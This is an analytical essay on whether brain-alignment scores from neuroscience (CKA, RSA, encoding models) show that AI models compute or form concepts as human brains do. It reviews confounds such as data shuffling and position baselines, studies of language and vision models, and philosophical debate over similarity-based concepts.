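Shen and colleagues' correlation between capability and brain scores depends on CKA. Bias could produce a correlation in the same direction if they did not correct the scores for width, or if they chose the best layer for each brain region without allowing for the number of layers they searched.

The possible effect of width depends heavily on the number of photographs. When the two widths differ, the chance level of CKA for independent units becomes approximately

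√[ d_x / (n + d_x) × d_y / (n + d_y) ]

For a brain region with 500 voxels and a set of 10,000 photographs, the chance score would be about 0.06 for a model 768 units wide and 0.12 for one 4,096 units wide. With 1,000 photographs, the chance scores would be 0.38 and 0.52. Real voxels and units are correlated, so the actual chance scores would be lower, but only a shuffled control would show how much lower. Such a control can be quick. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, 200 shuffles for one pair of layers took about 20 milliseconds on an old graphics card.

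RSA avoids most of the width problem, but a researcher who reports the best of many layers still has to account for having tried the others. If the early version of Brain-Score used the same data to pick a model's best layer and to calculate its final score, models with more layers had more chances to score well.

Waehner and colleagues used a time shift as a control in their EEG study. This suits brain recordings better than shuffling single readings, because readings a few moments apart resemble each other. Shuffling would destroy that resemblance and set the chance level too low.

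### What coarse agreement can establish

Even after correction, a brain score may mostly reflect broad distinctions. If CKA between a model and a brain also depends on a few large dimensions, a model could score well by separating animals from buildings and indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A high score would still be evidence against the idea that the model divides up the world in a way people couldn't recognise, and it might help engineers find the part of the model that represents animals.

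A model could confuse a death cap with an edible mushroom, or persuasion with manipulation, and still match the brain closely on photographs of kitchens, dogs and beaches, so a high alignment score would not show that it makes these distinctions. A low score on fine distinctions is also inconclusive, because it might come from noise in the scanner. To tell scanner noise from a failure of the model, researchers would have to hold the broad category fixed, for example by showing people hundreds of mushrooms, and compare the model's score with the agreement between two people's brains.

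Some brain studies already test for more detail than CKA does. In Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla's picture-matching test, for example, another person's brain did much better than any of the AI models. But the test's gallery of 515 pictures is even smaller than the one Huh and colleagues used, and broad content may be enough to tell many of the pictures apart. It would be useful to know how quickly the scores fall as the gallery grows. If the best model's score fell much faster than another person's, this would suggest that people share fine distinctions the model lacks.

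## Can a model score highly without computing as the brain does?

A model could predict brain activity accurately without computing as the brain does, just as the shadow on a sundial predicts the position of a watch's hands almost perfectly on a sunny day. The sundial and the watch both track the time, but they work in completely different ways. Yet people often treat a high brain alignment score as evidence of shared computation, meaning that the model and the brain get from an input to a response by similar steps.

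A high score supports shared computation only if models are less likely to reach it without shared computation. Let C be the claim that the model computes as the brain does, and S a high score. Bayes' rule gives the belief that someone should hold after seeing the score:

P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / [ P(S | C) × P(C) + P(S | not C) × P(not C) ]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially gives C a probability of 0.30 and thinks a model that computes as the brain does would score highly with probability 0.9. The probability they should give C after seeing a high score then depends on how likely a model that computes differently would be to score highly too.

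| Probability of a high score without shared computation | Belief after a high score | Belief after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If a model that doesn't compute as the brain does still has a 0.7 probability of scoring highly, a high score barely changes the probability that a model is brain-like. Ten independent high scores would raise it to about 0.84, but if all ten have the same flaw, they provide little more evidence than one. Much of the dispute about brain scores is therefore about how easily a model could score well for some other reason.

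### Position, word rate and the order of the data

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model, GPT2-XL, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the brain better, and the researchers took this as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language.

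Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. They found that Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the data before dividing it, so one sentence of a passage could be in the training set and the next in the test set. Brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other, partly for reasons unrelated to what the person is reading, so a model can raise its score just by representing neighbouring sentences as similar.

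To see how much this mattered, the researchers built a baseline with no information about language. It assigns similar vectors to sentences from the same passage and unrelated vectors to sentences from different passages. With shuffled data, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL, or better, in all three data sets. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed well above zero.

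They then asked what explained the remaining match. A second baseline recorded only the position of the words in a passage, sentence or story and the rate at which they arrived. For one data set, they added GloVe, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector whatever its context. They calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success these baselines could account for:

share = 1 − [ R²(baseline + GPT2-XL) − R²(baseline) ] / R²(GPT2-XL)

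Suppose GPT2-XL alone explains 10% of the variance, the baseline alone explains 9%, and the two together explain 11%. GPT2-XL adds only two percentage points to the baseline, so the baseline accounts for the other eight of GPT2-XL's ten points, or 80%. In the actual results, the baseline's share was at least that high.

| Recordings | Baseline | Share of GPT2-XL's success | Where GPT2-XL added significantly |
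|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people reading passages (fMRI) | Position, word rate and GloVe | Over 85% | About 3.4% of voxels |
| Five people reading sentences (electrodes on the brain) | Position and word rate | Over 80% | About 4.7% of electrodes |
| Five people listening to stories (fMRI) | Position and word rate | Nearly 100% | No brain region |

Three other language models gave similar results. Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of the match between the brain and an untrained copy of GPT2-XL. Other researchers had taken untrained models' high scores as a sign that the networks' design is itself brain-like. This result removes most of the support these recordings gave that idea.

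The overlap does not prove that the trained model's match is spurious. GloVe contains information about what words mean, which is part of what a brain has to process. In the sentence-reading data, activity at many electrodes also rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, so word position alone would predict it. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a response to position from a response to content that varies with position.

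They also limit their conclusions to these three data sets. Of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other language recordings, only one had shuffled the data. Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, assessed an earlier version of their paper and called its methodological criticisms correct. He worried, however, that readers would apply them to a whole field that had mostly avoided the error. He pointed out that the data sets were small and unusual. The link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity disappeared in the reanalysis once the researchers left out models such as GloVe, but it had appeared elsewhere in much larger samples.

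In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) tested 32 network designs at 100 stages of training. Networks that were better at predicting words from their context tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. This is good evidence that training on language produces information the brain also has. It is weaker evidence that the networks compute as the brain does, because a network that learns to predict words also learns much else.

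### How a text model predicts the auditory cortex

Language models trained only on text have never processed sound, yet they predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to stories. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, attributes this to word length. Words with more letters tend to have more sounds, so a model that represents the letters can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds. When her group located and disrupted a text model's knowledge of word length, she writes, the model's ability to predict this activity immediately vanished.

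Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, a study that Toneva co-wrote, tested many such features. Six people had both read and listened to the same stories in a scanner. For each two-second reading, let W be the model's activity and L a simple feature, such as the number of letters. The researchers used a regression to predict W from L, and kept only what the regression could not predict:

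remainder = W − Lθ

Researchers removed a feature from the model's representations, then fitted an encoding model to what remained. If the brain score drops, the feature must have contributed to the original score.

Simple features entirely explained the three text models' match with the auditory cortex. But removing those features had little effect on the models' match with brain areas that process language at a later stage, such as the angular gyrus. By contrast, two models trained on speech still matched the early auditory areas after the simple features were removed, but lost all their predictive power in the later language areas.

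In two clear cases from this experiment, a model scored highly without doing the computation its score might suggest. The experiment is also some of the better evidence in favour of brain scores, because the text models' match with the later language areas survived the same test, which could have eliminated it. But the control only covers features that somebody thought to remove. Toneva says her group caught the error only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. They understand the areas that process meaning much less well, so a misleading correlation there would be harder to notice.

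### Different designs with similar scores

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer lets every patch exchange information with every other patch. Conwell and colleagues found that the two kinds of network predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well. If the two process images differently, at least one of them reached its score without processing images as the brain does.

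The same problem arises in language. Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent difference between the brain scores of transformers and recurrent networks when they held out whole passages. A transformer can access each earlier word separately, whereas a recurrent network processes one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Recurrence seems closer to how people must handle speech, since they hear words one after another.

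Grujičić's *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* describes a study by Storrs and colleagues in which networks with different designs matched the brain's object-recognition pathway equally well. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks had developed similar representations, and that any design features responsible for the match were ones they all shared. This is reasonable, and close to what Huh and colleagues would predict. If they are right, the differences in design don't matter to the match, so the score can support convergence in what the networks represent but can't show how they arrive at those representations.

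Grujičić also objects that the results of similarity analysis depend on how researchers measure the difference between patterns of activity. Suppose three units respond to one picture with activity of 1, 2 and 3, and to another with 2, 4 and 6. The dissimilarity between these patterns is zero if measured as 1 minus the correlation, because they differ only in strength, but about 3.7 if measured as Euclidean distance. The first measure assumes that the brain uses only the relative pattern of activity, while the second assumes that overall strength matters too. Grujičić argues that neuroscientists have no agreed way to decide which of these mechanisms is relevant to recognising objects.

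The most direct way to test whether a score can identify a computation is to apply it to a system whose computation is already known. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Yena Han, Tomaso Poggio and Brian Cheung used artificial networks in place of brains and checked whether linear encoding models and CKA would pick out the right design from a set of candidates. The methods were inconsistent, and the results depended considerably on which images the researchers used. A real brain is noisier and probably less like any of the candidates, so identifying its computation from a score should be even harder.

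On this evidence, 0.7 doesn't seem too high a guess for the chance that a model would get a high raw score without computing as the brain does. In two of the three language data sets, position and word rate alone predicted brain activity as well as GPT2-XL did. The chance should be lower for a score that stays high under tests like Oota and colleagues', but nobody has measured it.

### Do language models fail a stricter test?

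Xiao Jia's preprint *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) takes the criticism much further. It introduces a test called L-PACT, which has four main requirements:

- The model must predict new brain activity better than simple features do, and better than the best of several controls. These include random features that change as slowly as the real ones, and the model's own features shifted in time.
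- The model's pattern of match across many brain sites must resemble the pattern that brain recordings produce.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as where sentences end, must mainly harm the prediction of brain responses related to that information.
- The match must be large enough relative to the agreement between brain recordings.

Each requirement counts as 1 if the model meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and Jia multiplies them:

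G = g₁ × g₂ × g₃ × g₄ × c × ρ

The last two terms indicate whether the result survives the strictest controls (c) and whether it replicates (ρ). If any term is zero, the product is zero, so an excellent prediction score can't compensate for a failure on another term.

Jia applied the test to six fairly small language models and three sets of brain recordings, made while people watched films, listened to a podcast or heard stories. None of the 146 integrated comparisons passed the test or met even one of its four main requirements. Jia concludes that controls explain all the apparent matches.

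Jia also ran positive controls to check that the test could be passed. All 108 valid estimates of agreement between brain recordings exceeded the minimum. In the film data, Jia replaced the language model with brain recordings from another run, and these met the second requirement on all nine summary measures. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed the entire test.

These controls show that parts of the test work, but Jia did not use brain recordings to check the first or third requirement, so only a simulation is known to have passed every requirement. In the podcast data, one person's brain failed the second requirement when it stood in for another's, so a language model's failure on the same data is only weak evidence that it computes differently from the brain.

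The larger weakness is that only 35 of the 414 raw prediction scores were positive, even before Jia applied any control. A model that predicts nothing can't beat a control, whatever it has in common with the brain. L-PACT was designed to test whether high scores have explanations other than brain-like computation, but there were hardly any high scores to test. Even unrelated features should produce more positive correlations by chance, so there may have been a problem with the data processing or model fitting.

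Jia's follow-up, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), uses the same three data sets and eight language models. This time, 67 of 432 comparisons passed a test of prediction alone. Yet only 5,541 of 11,232 raw scores (49%) were positive, about what chance would give. The average correlation per participant was 0.006 in the film data, 0.003 in the podcast data and almost exactly zero in the MEG data. For comparison, Caucheteux and King's untrained networks averaged 0.018 on different MEG recordings.

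L-PACT is therefore a useful list of what researchers would have to show to support a strong claim about shared computation, but it is weak evidence that the matches found by other laboratories are spurious.

### The case for brain scores

In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found that the last layer of each of six language models was the best at predicting the next word, but the layer that best matched the brain was 40% to 70% of the way through the model. This is evidence against the idea that language models match the brain only because both predict the next word. If that were the only reason, the layers that predict it best should also match the brain best.

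They propose that the match comes from abstraction, meaning features of language that one can't read off the surface of the words. As a rough measure of this, they used a layer's intrinsic dimension, approximately the number of independent ways its representations vary. Earlier work had found that this number peaks in the layers where language models build complex features of grammar and meaning.

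| Relation to brain score, across layers of the six language models | fMRI | Electrodes on the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Error in predicting the next word | −0.63 | −0.31 |

Intrinsic dimension tracked brain scores more closely than prediction error did in both kinds of recording. When Cheng and colleagues put both quantities into one statistical model of all the networks, including three trained on speech, prediction error no longer had any effect on the fMRI scores. Intrinsic dimension and brain scores also rose together during training, and both rose when they trained models directly on brain data.

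This is a serious answer to the suggestion that brain scores mostly reflect word counts and timing. The fMRI scores came from whole held-out stories, so the flaw in the shuffled data doesn't apply. Other explanations are still possible, since a layer with more dimensions gives a regression more predictors. The relationship was also much weaker in the speech models. Even if the explanation is right, it identifies only what information models and brains share, not how either extracts it. Cheng and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the match reflects a shared objective or just complex learners exposed to the same structure.

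Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Scrambling the order of the words before giving them to a model leaves the individual words intact, so any fall in the brain score must come from something beyond single words. Part of that fall could still come from worse prediction of the next word. To remove this part, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on other parts of the chapter, stopping when scrambling harmed its word prediction by about the same amount as it harmed the original's. They then compared the two falls:

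(tuned − tuned scrambled) − (original − original scrambled)

The calculation should cancel out the effects of single words and next-word prediction. A difference remained in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus. Merlin and Toneva suggest that it reflects meaning that depends on several words together, which distinguishes "Harry throws the broom" from "The broom throws Harry". The calculation assumes that brain scores rise linearly as word prediction improves. Merlin and Toneva cite Schrimpf and colleagues for this, now a doubtful source, but they also found a correlation of 0.61 in their own data.

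In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) tested whether any large network of the right design would match the brain. He compared 19 language models with three models of a similar design trained on proteins. The protein models did not match the brain. The language models' match remained when he compressed the brain data from about 200,000 dimensions to 50, which suggests that it was not a by-product of having so many measurements.

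The protein comparison makes it unlikely that size and design alone produce high scores. But Parra's 243 sentences appear to come from the passage-reading data that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. If his procedure put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets, it would have favoured language models in particular, because they represent sentences on the same topic as similar and there is no reason to expect a protein model to do so.

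### Prediction as a first filter

I think the most convincing defence of brain scores is the weaker claim that they can rule models out even if they can't confirm them, because a model that can't predict brain activity is unlikely to compute as the brain does. In the invented example at the start of this section, if models that compute differently score highly 70% of the time, a high score raises the probability of shared computation only from 0.30 to 0.36, but a low score cuts it to 0.13.

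The filter works only if the recordings are good enough for a correct model to score highly on them. The recordings behind L-PACT's near-zero scores do not meet this condition, so those scores should not count heavily against language models.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction between a tool and a computational model. An ordinary score may be enough to choose a network that predicts the visual cortex well, which is useful for designing experiments, but a claim that the network works like it needs stronger evidence. Toneva would treat AI models somewhat like laboratory mice. Researchers would first have to work out how a model operates, and could then alter it to develop and test ideas about the brain.

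### Stricter comparisons with the brain

Höfling et al. propose one such stronger test. They check whether a model reproduces the pattern of relationships between brain areas, rather than scoring each area separately. Models that seemed equivalent when scored one area at a time differed sharply on this test.

The NeuroAI Turing test, which Aran Nayebi and others proposed in 2025, sets a standard for how closely a model should match the brain. Alan Turing's original test assessed whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The new version also requires the model's internal activity to match a person's brain activity as closely as other people's brain activity does. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla's picture-matching experiment made this kind of comparison, and the models matched a person's brain activity much less closely than another person's did.

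The standard is sensible because it doesn't require a model to copy one person's peculiarities, but how hard it is to meet depends on the measure. If the measure picks up only the difference between animals and buildings, a model could easily be as close to a brain as another brain is. The model also has an advantage because its activity contains no scanner noise, whereas the noise in a recording of someone's brain makes that recording a worse predictor of another brain.

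*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) introduces target-space recovery, a measure of which parts of a brain's response a model predicts. The researchers used brain recordings from eight people who had each seen the same 515 pictures several times, and examined visual areas from V1 to V4. They split each person's repeated viewings into two halves and found the dimensions of the response that they could reliably predict in one half from the other. They then weighted each dimension by how consistently it appeared.

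They then predicted the same person's responses from a model, or from someone else's brain. The predicted responses span a limited set of directions, Q. The recovery of dimension *j* is

recovery(j) = ‖Qᵀuⱼ‖²

which is 1 if the predictions fully include that dimension and 0 if they miss it. The overall recovery of the first *k* dimensions is their weighted average:

( ω₁ × recovery(1) + … + ωₖ × recovery(k) ) / ( ω₁ + … + ωₖ )

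Suppose a brain area has two reliable dimensions, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. One model recovers all of the first and none of the second. Another recovers 75% of the first and all of the second. Both have an overall recovery of 0.80, so the difference in what they captured is clear only when the dimensions are scored separately.

In the real data, three dimensions accounted for 88.6% of the weight on average. Other people's brains recovered 96% of the leading dimension and 87% of the first ten. Nakamura and colleagues also found cases in which a trained vision network and an untrained one predicted brain activity about equally well but recovered different dimensions. An ordinary score would not have shown this difference. These cases are also further evidence that a network can score well without training.

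Even this test compares only information, and two systems could recover all the same dimensions by different steps. To test more directly for shared computation, researchers would need to intervene, for example by disabling part of a model and checking whether its errors match those of people with damage to the corresponding brain area. L-PACT's third requirement changes only the model, so it cannot make this comparison.

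### What the convergence arguments need

The platonic representation hypothesis does not require shared computation, because learners that work differently could still arrive at the same similarity structure. Natural latents don't require it either. For example, two nurses can both find out a patient's temperature, one with a thermometer and the other with an infrared camera. Most of the evidence against shared computation therefore does not count against either hypothesis, and the finding that different designs score alike slightly supports both.

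The case for convergence depends on what kind of information the model and the brain share. Agreement about word length or position in a story would be real but trivial convergence, since almost any system that processes the story could pick up these features. The text models' match with the later language areas remains after researchers remove such features, and results like this matter most for convergence.

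Cao and Yamins's no-miracles argument is more vulnerable, because it works only if trained networks would be unlikely to predict monkey vision so well without computing as the brain does. Their comparison with untrained networks supports the claim that training on the task produces information the brain also uses, but it does not show whether the trained network uses that information in the same way.

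The difference matters most for inputs unlike those in the experiments. When conditions change, two systems that work in the same way should mostly continue to agree, but two that merely share information may agree only while the conditions that linked them hold. For example, a sundial and a watch agree until a cloud covers the sun.

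## Does a matching similarity structure mean matching concepts?

Supporters of the convergence hypotheses have to assume that if a model and a brain arrange inputs in the same way, they share concepts, even if they compute differently. Philosophers argued about this assumption in the 1990s, long before anyone could test it on a large model.

### Concepts as positions in a space

It is hard to say when two people have the same concept, because they rarely have all the same beliefs about anything. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that their concepts need only be similar, not identical. He described a concept as a position in a space of many dimensions, and two people's concepts as similar if their positions are similar. In his example of faces, each dimension is a feature that affects how alike two faces look, such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie close together.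 His diagram had three dimensions, though he thought people's real space for faces probably had at least twenty.

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, philosophers at Rutgers University, objected that you can compare positions in two spaces only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If you know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and your neighbour has never heard of Guadalajara, your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that your neighbour's space lacks. Churchland's theory doesn't specify how much this difference matters.

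Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed getting round the problem by comparing distances instead of positions. They trained networks with different numbers of hidden units and differently coded inputs on the same categorisation task. They then measured how far apart each network's responses to different inputs were, and found that the networks had arranged the inputs in similar ways. Churchland called this a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore.

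The method is much the same as RSA. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, presented RSA to neuroscientists as a solution to a practical version of the same problem, that of matching a model's units to the voxels in a scan. Anyone who infers shared concepts from a high RSA score is therefore repeating Churchland's argument:

1. To have a concept is to represent things at a certain place in a space.
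2. Only relative positions matter, so two systems have similar concepts if they arrange the same things in similar ways.
3. The distances between a system's patterns of activity show how it arranges things.
4. If those distances match, the two systems have similar concepts.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that the argument confuses two kinds of space. In a neural space, each dimension is a neuron and a position is a pattern of activity. In a semantic space, each dimension is a property, such as redness or nose width. Laakso and Cottrell compared neural spaces, but Churchland's theory is about semantic ones. To apply their results to his theory, he would have to show that similar patterns of activity always have similar meanings, and Fodor and Lepore find no argument for this in his work.

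Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives a dimension its meaning. It can't be a position in some further space, because the dimensions of that space would need meanings too. As they read him, Churchland answers that a dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it. They don't object to this, but they ask why the concept of a dog couldn't get its meaning directly from dogs in the same way, without a space. The question is also awkward for RSA, because a table of distances doesn't record what caused the activity, and on Churchland's account the cause is what makes a dimension represent redness.

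One of their counterexamples is less of a problem for RSA. Someone might agree with you about how hard and heavy rocks are, but also believe that rocks are more alive than turtles. The two of you agree on every dimension you share, yet you seem to have different concepts of a rock. This is a problem for the view, which Fodor and Lepore attribute to Churchland, that concepts carry over whenever one space fits inside a larger one. But RSA compares all the distances, so it would detect the disagreement as long as the researchers tested turtles. Suppose you both give rocks, bricks and turtles scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for hardness and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for weight. For you, a rock is 0.10 away from a brick and 0.42 from a turtle. For the other person, who also scores them 0.9, 0 and 0.6 for being alive, a rock is 0.91 away from a brick and only 0.52 from a turtle.

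Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity would be enough even if someone could measure it. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and what someone ought to do can depend on a respect in which they differ. A dying man in a coma is in a state similar to death, but he isn't dead. Imitation diamonds resemble real ones, but few people would pay the same for both. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without. Similarity also doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. A cat is like a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is like an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat isn't like an explosion. Fodor and Lepore argue that a theory based on similarity therefore can't explain how word meanings combine into sentence meanings.

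Rough similarity is a reasonable standard for an AI system that only needs to recognise roughly what people recognise, such as one that sorts holiday photographs. It is less reasonable for concepts such as death or consent, where people often care most about the borderline cases.

### An example with a perfect score

Suppose two systems sort acts by how wrong they are. System A uses only visible injury, while system B uses only lack of consent. Researchers test both on four acts and then think of a fifth.

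| Act | Visible injury (system A) | Lack of consent (system B) |
|---|---|---|
| A handshake between friends | 0 | 0 |
| A shove in a queue | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A punch in a street fight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A stabbing | 1 | 1 |
| New case: a painless medical examination that the patient had refused | 0 | 1 |

The two features have equal values in each of the four tested acts, so all six pairs of acts are the same distance apart in both systems. For example, the shove and the punch are 0.5 apart, and the handshake and the stabbing are 1 apart. RSA therefore gives a correlation of 1. CKA would also be 1, and a regression could predict either system perfectly from the other. A person who cares about both features would also match each system perfectly, because all her distances would be larger by the same factor, √2.

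System A represents the refused examination as identical to the handshake, while system B represents it as identical to the stabbing. Adding this act to the other four lowers the RSA score from 1 to −0.13.

In a realistic test, though, the researchers might hardly notice the drop in the score. If they had already tested 100 acts, 25 at each of the four values, adding the refused examination would lower the score only to 0.95. Because brain recordings are noisy, they would be unlikely to take that score as a sign that the two systems disagree about whether consent matters.

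Using thousands of varied stimuli in an RSA experiment makes it unlikely that two different features will match by accident, but it doesn't remove correlations that exist in the world. Injury and lack of consent go together because people rarely consent to being injured, and a larger sample of ordinary acts would preserve that correlation. To break it, researchers have to look for acts that have one feature without the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a similar warning about using RSA to compare networks with primate vision, arguing that some of the contradictory findings in that field could come from researchers drawing incorrect conclusions about mechanism.

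Fodor and Lepore's objection therefore holds only in a narrower form. Although comparing distances can show that two systems have different concepts, a match can't establish which property either system represents.

### How people and models group objects

Psychologists often study people's concepts with an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. The third object changes from trial to trial, so people compare the same two objects in many respects. The largest collection of these judgements has 4.7 million, from about 12,000 people, on 1,854 everyday objects such as almonds and satellites.

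Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million questions to two AI models. ChatGPT-3.5 read a description of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. For people and for each model, the researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on every dimension. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, and the probability that objects *a* and *b* go together, leaving *c* as the odd one out, is

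P(a, b together) = exp(s_ab) / [ exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc) ]

If an almond and a walnut have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to a satellite, the satellite is the odd one out with a probability of 0.69.

Separate sets of 66 dimensions for people, Gemini and ChatGPT predicted 64.1% of people's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 56.7% of ChatGPT's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Many of the dimensions were easy to name, and all three sets included dimensions for animals, food and technology. Sorting objects into 18 categories using ChatGPT's dimensions gave the right category 83% of the time, compared with 87% using people's. This is good evidence that the models, which were not trained on the task, had learned much of how people group everyday things.

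The differences are mostly about the senses. People had dimensions for white, red, black and tube-shaped things, which the models lacked. In one set of three objects, people chose by redness and ChatGPT by whether an object was protective. The models also split some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that lacking a dimension doesn't mean lacking the ability to recognise something, since people can recognise vegetables even though their choices mostly depended on a broader food dimension. By the same reasoning, the models may represent red without relying on it in this task. The researchers suggest that telling a model to attend to colour would bring its choices closer to people's.

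Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but their threshold is low. A dimension only has to correlate with its counterpart at more than 0.2, so the two may share only 4% of their variance. With a threshold of 0.4, or 16% of the variance, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's match a human one.

The researchers also compared the dimensions with fMRI recordings, after estimating each dimension's value for the photographs that people had viewed in the scanner. Under RSA, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as those derived from people's own choices, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. With an encoding model, ChatGPT's did 90% as well and Gemini's nearly matched the human ones. A reader could not tell from the encoding score alone that ChatGPT's dimensions included none for colour.

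A model's answers can also look more human than its internal activity. Du and colleagues found that the similarities implied by the answers of Qwen2-VL, an open-weights model that accepts images, correlated with people's at 0.70, while those in its activity correlated at only 0.42. They took the activity from the part that processes images, so the language part may have held similarities closer to people's. For Llama 3.1, which processes only text, the two figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

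Other evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when language models infer a concept from their prompt, their representations converge on a common structure that predicts people's judgements and corresponds closely to brain activity. But *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words and found that the models did not recover the aspects of concepts that depend on the senses and movement. For example, a model trained only on text might represent which foods and drinks go with lemons but poorly represent what it is like to bite one.

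### An "animal" dimension that responds to cages

A dimension can have the same label in a person and a network but respond to different things. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared people's odd-one-out judgements of 1,854 objects with the representations in VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The network can't answer questions, so the researchers used its activity for 24,102 photographs of those objects to work out which two of any three it represented as most alike. From 20 million such choices they derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people.

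The overall RSA correlation was 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80. Twelve people named the network's dimensions without much difficulty, and the usual methods of interpreting networks seemed to confirm the names. Heat maps showed that the relevant part of each picture affected the dimension. New images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its name. Changing the colour, shape or background of a picture mostly had the expected effect.

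The researchers found the problem only when they compared the network's dimensions directly with people's and looked for pictures on which the two disagreed. The network's "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages, mesh and natural objects. This may be because cages and mesh often appear in photographs of animals. If so, the network relies partly on something that usually accompanies the property people care about, which makes this a real case of the problem in the injury and consent example. A dimension for string-like things also responded to objects that were nothing like string.

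To find which dimensions mattered for each choice, Mahner and colleagues then removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the probabilities. Suppose that a dimension for food contributed 1.5 of the similarity of 2 between the almond and the walnut. Without it, every pair has a similarity of 0.5, and the probability that the satellite is the odd one out falls from 0.69 to 0.33, so food was the main reason for the choice. They found that people's choices depended mostly on what things are, while the network's depended more on how things look. In a sizeable share of cases, the person and the network made the same choice for different reasons.

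VGG-16 is a weak test of what AI systems can learn, because engineers trained it only to label photographs. Mahner and colleagues found the same emphasis on appearance in four other networks, but it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. They acknowledge that people's visual systems may also rely on appearance when recognising an object at a glance. Odd-one-out judgements give people time to think about what an object is for, which may explain part of the difference between their results and the networks'.

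### Similar structure, different choices

In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a task depends less on appearance. They gave three matching tasks to more than 200 networks and to macaques, American adults and children, and Tsimane people, an Indigenous group in Bolivia. In each task, the participant saw a sample and chose which of several options went with it. The easiest task depended on similarity of appearance and meaning, the next on how regular a shape was, and the most abstract on relations. In a relational task, for example, the sample might be two identical circles, and the right answer two identical squares rather than a circle and a triangle.

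As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the macaques', moved further from those of human adults. RSA still showed that the networks shared internal structure with every human group. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of overlapping strategies and suggest that the networks resemble an earlier stage of human development or evolution. The result also fits a less favourable reading, in which the networks arrange the pictures much as people do but use that arrangement differently. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much structure the networks and people shared. On either reading, the RSA result alone would not have predicted the networks' choices on the relational task.

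### Inputs that a network can't tell apart

Researchers can search for inputs that a network and people respond to differently, rather than guessing which features to vary. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are physically different inputs that produce the same response. For example, two different mixtures of light can look the same to a person.

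To make a metamer for a network, the researchers show it a photograph, say of a dog, and record the activity A at one layer. They then start with an image *x* of random noise and adjust its pixels step by step to make this quantity as small as possible:

‖A(x) − A(dog)‖ / ‖A(dog)‖

If the difference gets close to zero, the layer's activity is nearly the same for the new image as for the dog. Later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so their activity is nearly the same too, and the network labels the new image "dog". The researchers kept an image only if the activity matched far better than it would for two random photographs and the label was the same.

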